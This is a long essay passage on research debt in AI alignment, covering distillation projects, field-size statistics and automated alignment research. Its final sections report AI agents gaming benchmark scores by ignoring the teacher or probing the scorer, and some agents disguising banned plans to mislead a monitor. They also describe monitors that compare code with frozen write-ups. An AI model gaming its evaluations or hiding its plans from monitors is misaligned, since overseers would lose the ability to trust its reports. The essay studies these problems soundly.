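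He answered that if an agent makes only one decision, an observer could just as well describe it as caring about its observations and not about the world behind them. With many decisions based on different information, a single model of the world can be simpler than a list of preferences about every combination of observations. Kwa's version adds the example of somebody who picks the highest-rated restaurants on one website and the lowest-rated on another. If enough choices conflict like this, no consistent taste in restaurants can explain them, so claiming that an agent has such a taste rules out some behaviour. This explanation had previously existed only in a comment thread, and Kwa saved later readers from having to find it there.

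He was still dissatisfied with the result. He thought the original point was fairly obvious and that he had used far too many words on it. He also thought distillers would achieve more by distilling the work of researchers who write less clearly than Wentworth, such as Christiano, or by interviewing people too busy to write their ideas down.

Assuming eight-hour days, Kwa spent about 24 hours to save Wentworth six of the eight he would otherwise have needed. That is a good trade only if one of Wentworth's hours is worth more than four of Kwa's. This calculation leaves out what Kwa learned, which may have been his main reward, but also what else a capable researcher like him could have done with the time.

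The $500 bounty didn't work either. Wentworth had declined to offer one himself because somebody would have to judge the entries. He told the sponsor to read Kwa's explanation and see whether the title now made sense. The sponsor spent two hours on the two posts but couldn't concentrate well enough to evaluate them, and gave up. He was still willing to pay if someone he trusted vouched for Kwa's version.

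### Finite factored sets in pictures

Magdalena Wache's "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures" (December 2022) was much better received. It explains alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant's theory of cause and time. Wache starts with a set of four shapes: a blue square, an orange square, a blue circle and an orange circle. Colour and form "factor" this set because every combination of the two picks out exactly one shape. The history of any other property is the smallest set of factors needed to work it out. One property comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

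She then uses this to infer a cause from data. Suppose an experiment produces two bits, *X* and *Y*, with these frequencies:

| *X* | *Y* | Frequency | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | No |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 81% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | No |

*X* and *Y* are correlated, and the usual methods can't show which influences the other. A third variable, *Z*, records whether the two bits differ. They match in 10% of cases whether *X* is 0 or 1, so *Z* is independent of *X*. If *X* and *Z* are the factors, the history of *X* is just *X*, while the history of *Y* contains both, because both are needed to work out *Y*. In this model, *X* therefore comes before *Y*.

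The post has exercises throughout and pictures for almost every definition. A LessWrong curator praised both, although the pictures helped them less towards the end. LessWrong's index page *Finite Factored Sets* lists 183 points for Wache's post and 151 for Garrabrant's original. Points measure popularity among voters and don't show that anyone understood the theory. The comments are more informative because readers used the explanation to argue with it. One wrote a short program that produced the same table by choosing *Y* first and then *X*. Wache replied that this works only with exactly tuned probabilities, so the method has to assume that such coincidences don't happen. Others doubted that this assumption was justified here, since she had constructed *Z* for the purpose. Commenters also found a gap in her argument against a hidden common cause, and she rewrote the argument.

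Wache had advantages that Kwa lacked. Garrabrant's theory was new, so it needed far more explanation than Wentworth's short argument. Wache also wrote the post in a distillation workshop that Wentworth ran at SERI MATS, and five people, including Garrabrant, gave her feedback. Two cases are too few to show which advantage mattered most, but both are consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a rewrite is worth more when each reader of the original loses many hours.

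### Why many of the results disappointed

Wache's post was unusual. A review of Wentworth's post describes a wave of distillation projects that followed it, though the reviewer wasn't sure how many the call had caused. Some results were great, but many felt "kinda meh", and the reviewer had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer's explanation was that students write distillations to learn a subject, which is reasonable, but most of them aren't yet skilled. Readers then have to search through more weak explanations to find a good one, which adds to the noise that Olah and Carter list as a form of research debt.

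The reviewer didn't blame Wentworth, who had called for people to specialize in distillation, rather than for more distillations. A contest or a training exercise can produce dozens of explanations without producing any specialists. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but it also means the proposal went largely untried.

Issa Rice had predicted the problem in May 2022. Rice argued that explaining is a skill that depends heavily on taste, that it is hard to learn alone, and that almost nobody can do it reliably. Encouraging or paying people to write explanations assumes that enough of them already know how. If they don't, they will produce many mediocre explanations. Mentorship better reflects how hard the skill is to learn, but each mentor can teach only a few people, and mentors often don't write down what they know. One commenter agreed from experience that most distillations on LessWrong,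 including many of their own, had been useful as learning exercises but useless to most other people.

Wentworth agreed with the criticism. He said his call had been worth writing because it took little effort, but that it hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. He saw one reason for optimism, which was that funders should find great explainers unusually easy to identify, since even non-experts can read their work. Readers may only think they have understood, but funders can guard against this by trying to use what they have learned. The unjudged bounty suggests that this is harder than it sounds, because even a willing sponsor may not find the time.

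### Exposition as a science

Rice proposed studying explanation itself instead. *Exposition as science* describes Rice's attempt to write the best possible solutions manual for Tao's undergraduate textbook on analysis. The manual gave each exercise its own searchable page with room for comments, several proofs where possible, and a section on how somebody might think of the solution. Rice covered about a third of the exercises before moving on. None of these techniques was hard to invent, but few solutions manuals used them, which suggested to Rice that people had hardly tried.

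Another of Rice's techniques is to sort mathematical examples into four kinds. For prime numbers, 7 is an obvious example and 10 an obvious non-example. The number 2 is a surprising example because it is even, and 91 is a surprising non-example because it looks prime but equals 7 × 13. Rice thinks most textbooks give mainly obvious examples and leave students to look for the others. Good students already do this, but an author who supplies all four kinds helps the other students too.

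Some proposals go beyond technique. Authors could write "discovery fiction", an invented story of how someone might have found an idea, which is roughly what Chow wanted for forcing. They could also look for a new perspective on a whole subject, as Sheldon Axler did when he rebuilt linear algebra to introduce determinants, which are notoriously unintuitive, as late as possible. Rice considers finding such a perspective the most important kind of improvement, because an author can use every small technique correctly and still miss the viewpoint that makes a subject easy. Rice also suggests writing from an explicit model of what the reader knows, expects and is likely to misunderstand at each point.

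The programme is promising but mostly untested. Rice calls the list disorganized and offers no measurements of whether readers learn more. One commenter pointed out that a theory of education already exists. Rice replied that a teacher can answer questions and notice confusion, which a written explanation can't do. That difference is real, but existing research is still relevant because psychologists have also run experiments on written texts. A reader of Wentworth's call proposed the easiest experiment, which borrows a method from software design. The author would sit next to someone from the intended audience, ask them to think aloud as they read, and watch where they get stuck. This takes perhaps an hour and directly checks for the false feeling of understanding that Wentworth worried about.

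### Who should do the explaining

Wentworth's proposal would let researchers leave more of the explaining to specialists. A mathematician who had worked in both arithmetic and enumerative geometry commented on the call and was sceptical. In arithmetic geometry, authors do much of the work of making themselves clear. Poor and incomplete explanations are standard in enumerative geometry, which counts the geometric objects that meet given conditions. This sometimes lets researchers move faster, but it leaves gaps in the foundations that eventually cause a lot of trouble. Authors also miss critical points that they would have noticed if they had written out the details.

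The mathematician added that many colleagues would recognize the difference between the fields, but not all would consider it bad. The mathematician also said the complaint was about rigour, which often but not always goes together with clear explanation. The two fields also differ in more than their customs. Still, the second objection applies directly to alignment. If authors discover their mistakes by writing explanations, a distiller who writes for them removes one way for them to check their work.

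Another researcher questioned whether distillation is a separate activity, arguing that researchers and distillers both start out confused and work until they are less so, and that a distiller who finds an error in the original has done original research. The researcher had spent much of the previous five months writing explanations and suspected that they had learned more from it than any reader would. One commenter made a similar point by calling *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 work on how a trained AI system could come to pursue goals of its own, one of the most valuable distillations in alignment. It organized ideas that many people in the field already used informally. A newcomer replied that it had been difficult at first, so even a distillation that experts admire may need a further distillation for beginners.

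Others defended specialists, arguing that some people who want to work on alignment may never be very good at original research but could explain it well, and that few people were doing that job. The best explanations, though, have mostly come from people who could also do the research. Editors without training in the subject can improve the writing, as they did in the experiment with economics papers, but Kwa's hardest task was working out why the theorem mattered.

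The most sensible division of work therefore leaves authors responsible for explaining what problem they are solving, why the result matters, and what a simple example looks like. Other people find these parts hardest to reconstruct, and the author can often supply them in a few sentences. Distillers can add exercises, pictures and connections to other work later, once it is clear that people want to use the result. Adjunct distillers fit this division better than independent ones because they can keep asking the author what a result is for.

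Paying distillers remains a problem. One commenter suggested paying them according to the points their explanations earn on the Alignment Forum. This would remove the need for a judge, but it would reward writers for pleasing readers, who can easily overestimate how well they understood a smooth text. Another commenter, who had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, worried that distilling could harm a writer's reputation. Academics may regard a distillation as something between plagiarism and laziness, the commenter warned, even if it properly credits the original. A salaried job would solve more of these problems than a prize. The 2022 job offer for communicating infra-Bayesianism was an early example, and the research organization Rethink Priorities said that year that some of its new staff would distill research as part of their work.

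The field of machine learning has no replacement for Distill. In November 2026 the Distill homepage still described the hiatus as indefinite, and Oderinwale found no successor in 2025. She notes that each article needed a subject expert, a web developer and a specialist in visualization, and proposes that authors share reusable diagrams. She also suggests that readers contribute, as they do to Wikipedia, but admits that most papers on alphaXiv, a website built for commenting on research, have no comments. Her proposal that universities and funders pay for explanations comes closest to addressing the obstacles that Distill's editors described. To guide funding, she recommends measuring how long people spend with an explanation and how much it improves their understanding. The contest, the practicum and the bounty all went ahead without such measurements.

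## Whether alignment's research debt is heavier than that of mature fields

Alignment researchers disagree about basic concepts, and few people explain the field's results well. Both are signs of research debt, but whether that debt is heavier than that of older fields depends on what "heavier" means. Alignment may be better off in one sense and worse off in another.

### Three meanings of "heavier"

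A "heavier" research debt can mean three things. The first is that people have left more explaining undone on results still in use. The second is that each newcomer loses more hours to poor explanation on the way to the research frontier. The third is that unexplained work piles up faster relative to what the field already has.

In the earlier illustration, a paper written in 10 hours needed 90 more hours of work, and each reader spent 9 extra hours on it. Suppose an old field has 50,000 such papers and a young one has 1,000. The old field's stock is 4.5 million hours, and the young field's is 90,000, a fiftieth as much. But newcomers to the old field learn most of what they need from good textbooks and read only 20 of the rough papers, which takes them 180 extra hours. The young field has no textbooks, so newcomers read 60 rough papers and spend 540 extra hours, three times as many. If each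 field then publishes another 1,000 rough papers, the old field's stock grows by 2% and the young field's doubles.

Nobody seems to have measured any of these quantities for a real field. The available figures are for things that should affect them, such as the number of researchers, papers and textbooks, and most cover AI safety as a whole rather than alignment.

### How many people there are, and how new they are

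The number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. A separate count of staff at safety organizations gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers in 2025, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. If those figures are right, at least half of the technical workers had joined since 2022.

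Both totals are probably too low. The staff count covers only organizations known for safety work, and a researcher at one of them objected that 18 would be a more accurate count there than the 10 listed. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from the training organization BlueDot Impact now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, almost all of them would be former BlueDot students, which is hard to believe.

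Fewer people work on alignment in a narrow sense. A researcher in one online discussion put the number at a few hundred. The post under discussion had argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, and several people replied that this left out most research on today's models. People in the field disagree about its size because they use "alignment" to mean different things.

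Machine learning is far larger. NeurIPS (2025), one of its main conferences, had 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions that year.

Newcomers are arriving in AI safety very fast. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two training organizations, Kairos and Constellation, that fellowships will train about 2,000 safety researchers in 2026. That is more than three for every technical researcher in the 2025 count. The true ratio is lower, since the count is incomplete and some people attend several fellowships, but even one trainee per established researcher would be a lot for a field to teach. If better written material saved each fellow 50 hours, it would save 100,000 hours that year, or about 50 years of full-time work.

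### A small literature, most of it recent

The best early description of the field's literature is *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), in which Kirchner and colleagues analysed its papers and posts. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mainly on the AI Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. Researchers used many media to exchange ideas faster, which Kirchner and colleagues thought had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. According to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

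Conferences have since become much more important. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) between 2019 and 2026. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025, and 999 in 2026 before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

The total of 2,328 safety papers is less than half of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Mathematics is larger still, and MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database, adds more than 100,000 items a year. The safety total leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, but these would have to outnumber the conference papers many times over for alignment's literature to come close in size to that of machine learning or mathematics.

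The recency of the papers is more worrying. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, compared with 43% of all papers at the three conferences. Hardly anyone has had time to review them, compare them or put them in a textbook. The exact numbers are uncertain because the model classified papers by their titles and abstracts and the boundary of "safety" is fuzzy, but a different boundary would probably not remove so steep a rise. Earlier growth was slower in a broader set of articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, when it was still only about 2% of all AI research.

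The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also found that safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. If citations are roughly proportional to readership, an unclear safety paper wastes about twice as much of readers' time as an equally unclear AI paper on another subject. However, a few famous papers may account for much of the safety average.

The authors have changed too. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did. The search missed some links, but most of the 2026 authors evidently work outside the community that writes on the Alignment Forum. They may not know its literature, and forum users may not follow theirs, so each group can repeat what the other has already learned.

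### Textbooks and courses

Alignment has far fewer textbooks than mathematics or machine learning. Euclid's *Elements* was a standard geometry textbook for about two thousand years, and mathematics students today can choose from about 300 volumes in a single series, Springer's Graduate Texts in Mathematics, which began in 1971. Machine learning has had general textbooks since at least Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997). Alignment textbooks include Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) and the AI Safety Atlas, which the French Center for AI Safety publishes free online.

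Hendrycks wrote for readers without a technical background, and much of his book is about other subjects, such as safety engineering and governance. The Atlas covers alignment itself in more detail, with chapters on scalable oversight and interpretability. Both books give newcomers a shared starting point that barely existed a few years ago, but neither can bring them fully up to date with research, because most of the papers are newer than Hendrycks's book. An online textbook is easier to keep current if someone has time to update it.

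A textbook also doesn't guarantee that people have digested a subject, as Chow's complaint about forcing showed. Mathematicians have an advantage mainly because they have had time to replace their worst textbooks with better ones.

Courses partly make up for the lack of books. BlueDot, which now has a team of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. By choosing what beginners should read and in what order, courses save each of them a search through thousands of posts and papers. This makes the field easier to enter and takes few staff, but the readings remain as hard as before.

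Beyond the basics, newcomers depend heavily on personal teaching. MATS, the fellowship at which Magdalena Wache wrote her explanation of finite factored sets, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Such close supervision could mean that the written material is inadequate, but doctoral supervisors in mathematics also teach only a few students at a time. Alignment's shortage of mentors is more unusual. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few experienced managers, and a 2026 review of hiring needs also found a shortage of senior researchers.

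One newcomer recalled finding the early reading confusing because the posts relied on unstated assumptions about each research agenda. Talking to people in a training programme cleared up much of the confusion, and the newcomer then wrote the introduction they had wanted when they started. Most such conversations are probably never written up.

Mainstream machine learning researchers have also noticed that their field's teaching material lags behind its research. NeurIPS (2026) invited people to propose lessons on technical ideas, including alignment techniques, that had underpinned many papers in the past year. The lessons will make up a full-day primer in Sydney on 7 December 2026, and the materials will then be free online. Contributors don't need to have invented the ideas they teach, so the primer gives explainers some of the recognition Olah and Carter wanted for them. It can also reduce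 research debt in alignment as well as in machine learning.

There is also good evidence that newcomers can contribute to some alignment work quickly. In the count of conference papers, MATS was credited with leading the most safety papers (48), ahead of the research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The method favoured fellowships, because it could credit them based on an acknowledgement. Even so, people in a training programme are producing research that passes peer review at leading conferences, whereas a mathematician usually studies for years before publishing anything.

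However, these fellows often arrive with machine-learning skills, and one account of MATS suggests that mentors increasingly select for the ability to run experiments and care less about knowledge of safety strategy. A fellow can therefore publish a good experiment without having worked through the older arguments about why alignment might be hard. This means the fellow has less to learn before contributing, but the research debt in the conceptual literature remains for someone else to reduce.

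### How soon results go out of date

A field whose results expire quickly can write off more of its debt. Mathematicians seldom get this relief, because a correct proof stays correct.

Some unclear AI safety papers from 2021 will never need a better explanation, so their research debt has in effect disappeared. One reason is that researchers change topics quickly. Until 2022, the largest group of safety papers at the three conferences was about adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and research on deception and monitoring grew from almost nothing. Another reason is that many findings concern particular models that their developers soon replace.

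Deciding which older work can go unexplained is harder in theoretical alignment. One forum user thought the theory was in a slump because large language models had made great progress without the deep understanding of intelligence that people had expected general AI to require. A theorist replied that he had considered this possibility ten years earlier, and that his group's methods were meant to apply to language models. If the forum user is right, much of the older theory can stay unexplained with little loss, but if the theorist is right, newcomers will need some of it.

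No one appears to have measured how long alignment results stay useful. Citations would be a poor guide, because people also cite obsolete papers for historical background.

### Research that stays inside companies

All these counts leave out work that nobody outside a company can read. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, and that developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. These findings are about models, not alignment research, but much alignment research depends on such details. If a company reports that a change in training made its model more honest but doesn't release the data or code, outsiders may understand the claim but be unable to check it or build on it.

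When a company publishes nothing about a discovery, outsiders have to rediscover it from scratch. This has happened in mathematics too. Clifford Cocks, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of public-key encryption in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method in 1977, and GCHQ kept its version secret until 1997. Secret mathematics is mostly confined to a few subjects, whereas secrecy in alignment affects research on the most capable models, which many people consider the most relevant research.

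Failed attempts are especially likely to stay private. If four companies each spend 1,000 hours learning that the same method doesn't work, they use 4,000 hours to learn something that one of them could have explained to the others in a few pages. One forum user argued that researchers who make commercial models more honest probably also learn a good deal about supervising AI systems, and regretted that they don't publish it.

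Companies do share some of their safety research. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51. But nobody outside the companies knows how much more they have done, so the published share could be most of the total or a small fraction. Some secrecy is reasonable, for instance when a paper would help people get around a model's safeguards.

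Unpublished company research fits the definition of research debt, because later researchers have to repeat it. But distillers can't reduce this part of the debt, since they can't explain a result until the company discloses it.

### Weighing the factors

| Factor | AI safety, including alignment | Machine learning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Over 1,000 full-time by 2025 (80,000 Hours) | 21,921 reviewers for one conference (NeurIPS) | No count on a similar basis |
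| Papers | 744 at three conferences in 2025 (conference count) | 12,249 at the same conferences, including the 744 | More than 100,000 new items a year (MathSciNet) |
| Share of 2019–2026 conference papers from the last two years | 75% (conference count) | 43% (conference count) | No comparable figure |
| Textbooks | Very few, the best known from 2024 | General textbooks since at least 1997 | Centuries of textbooks |
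| How soon results go out of date | Often quickly for findings about particular models; disputed for theory; not measured | Some ideas become central within a year (NeurIPS) | Correct proofs stay valid |
| Unpublished work | Amount unknown; omitted from publication counts (ETO) | Details of leading models increasingly withheld (Stanford HAI) | Mostly public, with exceptions such as cryptography |

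Alignment almost certainly has a smaller stock of debt than mathematics or machine learning. Its literature is so small that even very bad explanations would not create as much debt as mathematics has built up over decades. But alignment's debt is growing faster relative to its size. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of safety papers doubled, while the three conferences as a whole accepted 38% more papers. Machine learning still added far more papers in absolute terms, but it also has many more people who can explain them.

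The effort needed to enter the field is harder to judge, and it varies between kinds of alignment research. Nearly 90% of the safety papers at the three conferences belong to six areas: interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), safeguards and scalable oversight. The best argument that alignment has no unusual debt is that much of this work takes its methods and notation from machine learning, so students who know that field can already read it.

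But conferences mostly accept work that already suits them. Of the 2,328 papers, only 27 were on agent foundations, the theory of idealized agents. Nine were on AI control, meaning methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, and five were on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Newcomers to these subjects have to rely much more on preprints, reports and posts.

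Alignment's forums reward explanation to some extent. Wache's illustrated guide earned more points than the theory it explained, and any reader can ask an author a question in the comments, which few journals allow. This probably helps with theory, much of which appears on the forums. It matters less for the growing number of authors who publish elsewhere.

Alignment is harder to enter because some of its conceptual claims can't be settled by experiments. Two researchers can accept the same result on today's models, for example, and still disagree about what it implies for much more capable ones. To form an informed opinion, a newcomer has to find and compare arguments scattered over years of posts, whereas someone choosing between two image classifiers can compare their scores. Philosophers have had such disputes for much longer, but they have handbooks and encyclopedias that set out the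 main positions. Alignment is therefore hard to enter partly because it lacks good reference works, which people could write without first settling the disputes.

Alignment researchers may also have little time. The book explaining Freedman's disc theorem appeared forty years after the proof, and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years can't wait that long. But a deadline also limits how many people will read an explanation before it stops mattering, so it doesn't make every explanation more valuable. In the earlier illustration, the best writing time for *n* readers was 10√*n* hours. An introduction that all 2,000 of this year's research fellows need would justify about 450 hours of writing even if nobody read it after this year, while an explanation of a specialized result with 20 readers would justify about 45.

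## AI agents that produce and read alignment research

The earlier illustration gave the best writing times for people writing for other people, but AI agents can now write and read research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that running an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices, if an hour of an agent's writing improves an explanation as much as an hour of a person's, the best writing time for 100 human readers rises from 100 hours to about 610 when an agent is the writer. If a person writes for 100 agents instead, it falls to about 16 hours.

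Automation makes it easier to write good explanations for people, and a poor explanation does less harm if only machines read it. Automation also makes results easier to produce, so people have more to read, as they do with AI proofs in mathematics.

### Nine agents and one score

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine of these agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher represents people, and the strong student represents the more capable AI they may one day have to supervise.

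The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

where the best possible score is what the student achieves after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts for scoring, while the researchers were tuning existing methods.

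Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, produced a gain of only half a point, which could easily be chance. The summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical account calls the method one of their top methods and gives its score as 78%. If the technical account is right, the trial didn't test the 97% method. Both accounts warn that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

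A high score also didn't prove that a method solved the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but somebody had to look at how the methods worked to catch them. A field that relies on scores therefore still needs some explanations of its methods.

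So far, the agents' ideas have been easy to understand. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding them than they would have spent inventing them. One idea they call "alien" is to keep only the training examples whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples. It can be described in one sentence, so it is alien only in the sense that people might not have thought of it.

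Wen and colleagues worry that later systems could produce "alien science", ideas that people can't verify, if developers reward agents only for results. Science would then become "merely hill-climbing", which means raising a score without understanding why it rises. This would be worse than an unreadable proof that a proof assistant has accepted, because no such program can certify that a training method makes a model safe. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce legible work, but they don't test this.

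### Explaining a method before testing it

Chen and colleagues required explanation in their experiment. Working with small open models, their agents tried to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and answering confidently when unsure. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method was given about 30 minutes to train on one processor. An outside program then measured how much the method had narrowed the gap to a perfect score on several benchmarks.

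Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop them. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, which is better evidence that the methods work.

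An early test on a larger model was more encouraging than the April trial. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit.

The main runs produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. So before training a model, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" that described its method and the reasons for it. The mini-paper had to cite at least five earlier works and specify the data, the training objective and the settings. The system then froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its rationale after seeing the result. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, compared the mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out anything needed to reproduce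 the run. The evaluator scored only methods that had passed this check.

A rule that agents get no score unless they explain their work changes the incentive that makes human authors explain too little. Agents' time also costs little, and they have no rivals who might publish first. Anyone who runs automated researchers can impose this rule on them, though alignment researchers could hardly impose such a strict rule on one another.

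The rule has limits, since a text written before the experiment can't explain why the method worked. The monitor checks whether the description is accurate and complete, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing whether people understood the mini-papers. Even checking accuracy may be hard for a model. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models found fewer than 46% of the discrepancies between papers and their code.

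An agent that must explain its work may do so dishonestly. A second monitor, which read the agents' recorded reasoning after each run, caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In eight of those 39, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. None of those eight methods reached the top three for its failure, but an agent that hid its intentions better might have escaped notice.

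One pair of texts suggests that a complete description can still be hard to read. The best human idea and the best agent method for deception both center on training a model to give its own honest answer even when a prompt pressures it to say something else. The human idea's title roughly describes this, but the agent called its method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". A specialist might be able to reproduce the agent's method from its mini-paper, but a newcomer would struggle to see that the idea was familiar.

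Many of the mini-papers also repeated one another. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One good explanation of that approach could spare people from reading most of the sycophancy papers. Writing it is ordinary distillation, which an agent could attempt.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

The most important judgement in alignment is whether all the evidence together shows that the next AI system is safe to deploy, and benchmarks can't settle it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that agents could get this judgement badly wrong without intending any sabotage. The judgement depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", the paper's term for tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.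 One example is deciding how much a test on today's models reveals about a more capable one.

People also make mistakes on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to find. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The amount of work also pressures reviewers to hurry, and some future arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

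The agents' errors may also be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers then each provide two-to-one evidence that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is 1,024 to one, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which leaves the chance at about 33%. A reviewer who treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even though every paper could be correct within its stated uncertainty.

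Other sciences correct many errors by building on results and seeing what fails. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their paper is an argument about future research programmes and doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. Human researchers also share assumptions, so the difference between them and agents is partly one of degree. The point about approval is the most convincing, because it follows from how developers train the agents. Chen and colleagues accept the general concern and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

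Good explanation would help with some of these problems. If every paper stated its assumptions, a reviewer could see that all ten depended on the same one. A short account of how an agent designed its test might expose the revealing file name, and clear summaries would let reviewers cover more work. But authors can't list an assumption that nobody has noticed, and no explanation will help if people can't follow the argument. If developers train agents to write explanations that reviewers like, the explanations may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, which could make matters worse. It is safer to judge an explanation by whether it helps reviewers find deliberately planted errors.

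### Records written for machines

If people can't keep up with the research, agents could do most of the reading. Research debt might then matter much less, since an agent can easily read a badly written paper to the end. Liu and colleagues take this idea furthest and propose replacing the paper with a package of files for agents, containing the claims, the code, the raw evidence, and a branching history of the project that includes its dead ends. The package could often be compiled automatically, because researchers who work with coding agents already leave a written record of their decisions.

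They argue that ordinary papers create two problems for anyone who builds on them. The first, which they call the Engineering Tax, is missing detail. Of 8,921 things that experts considered necessary to reproduce 23 machine-learning papers, the papers fully specified only 45.4%. The second, the Storytelling Tax, is the omission of failures. In 24,008 runs by agents on a set of research-engineering tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Better records would not have saved all of that money, since many runs would have failed anyway. But an account of only the successful result would leave out much of what the agents tried.

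Liu and colleagues compared agents that had the new records with agents that had ordinary papers and, where available, the code.

| Test | New record | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the research | 93.7% | 72.4% |
| Questions about failed attempts only | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| Success at reproducing experiments | 64.4% | 57.4% |

The new format doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the records also included information from expert checklists and logs of failed runs that the other agents never saw. An agent with only the paper could hardly have answered questions about failures.

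Records of failure also had a drawback. Agents with the records made a useful start sooner on all five open-ended tasks but finished ahead on only three. On one of the other two, the agent without the record compressed the input in a way that earlier runs had never tried, while the agent with the record kept to the recorded approach. When an older, weaker model repeated those two tasks, the record helped it on both. A record of failures seems to help most when its reader is unlikely to find a better approach alone.

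These results only partly support the view that research debt matters less when agents read the research. Agents do much of the interpretive labour easily, but they can't recover what nobody wrote down. They also benefit from one another's explanations. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents shared findings, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%. Removing the shared survey of earlier research lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, so the differences are suggestive at best.

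For much research, people could still rely on agents to do the reading. If one agent improves another's method and a reliable test measures the final product, people don't need an explanation of the steps in between. Group theorists did something similar when they used the list of finite simple groups without learning the proof.

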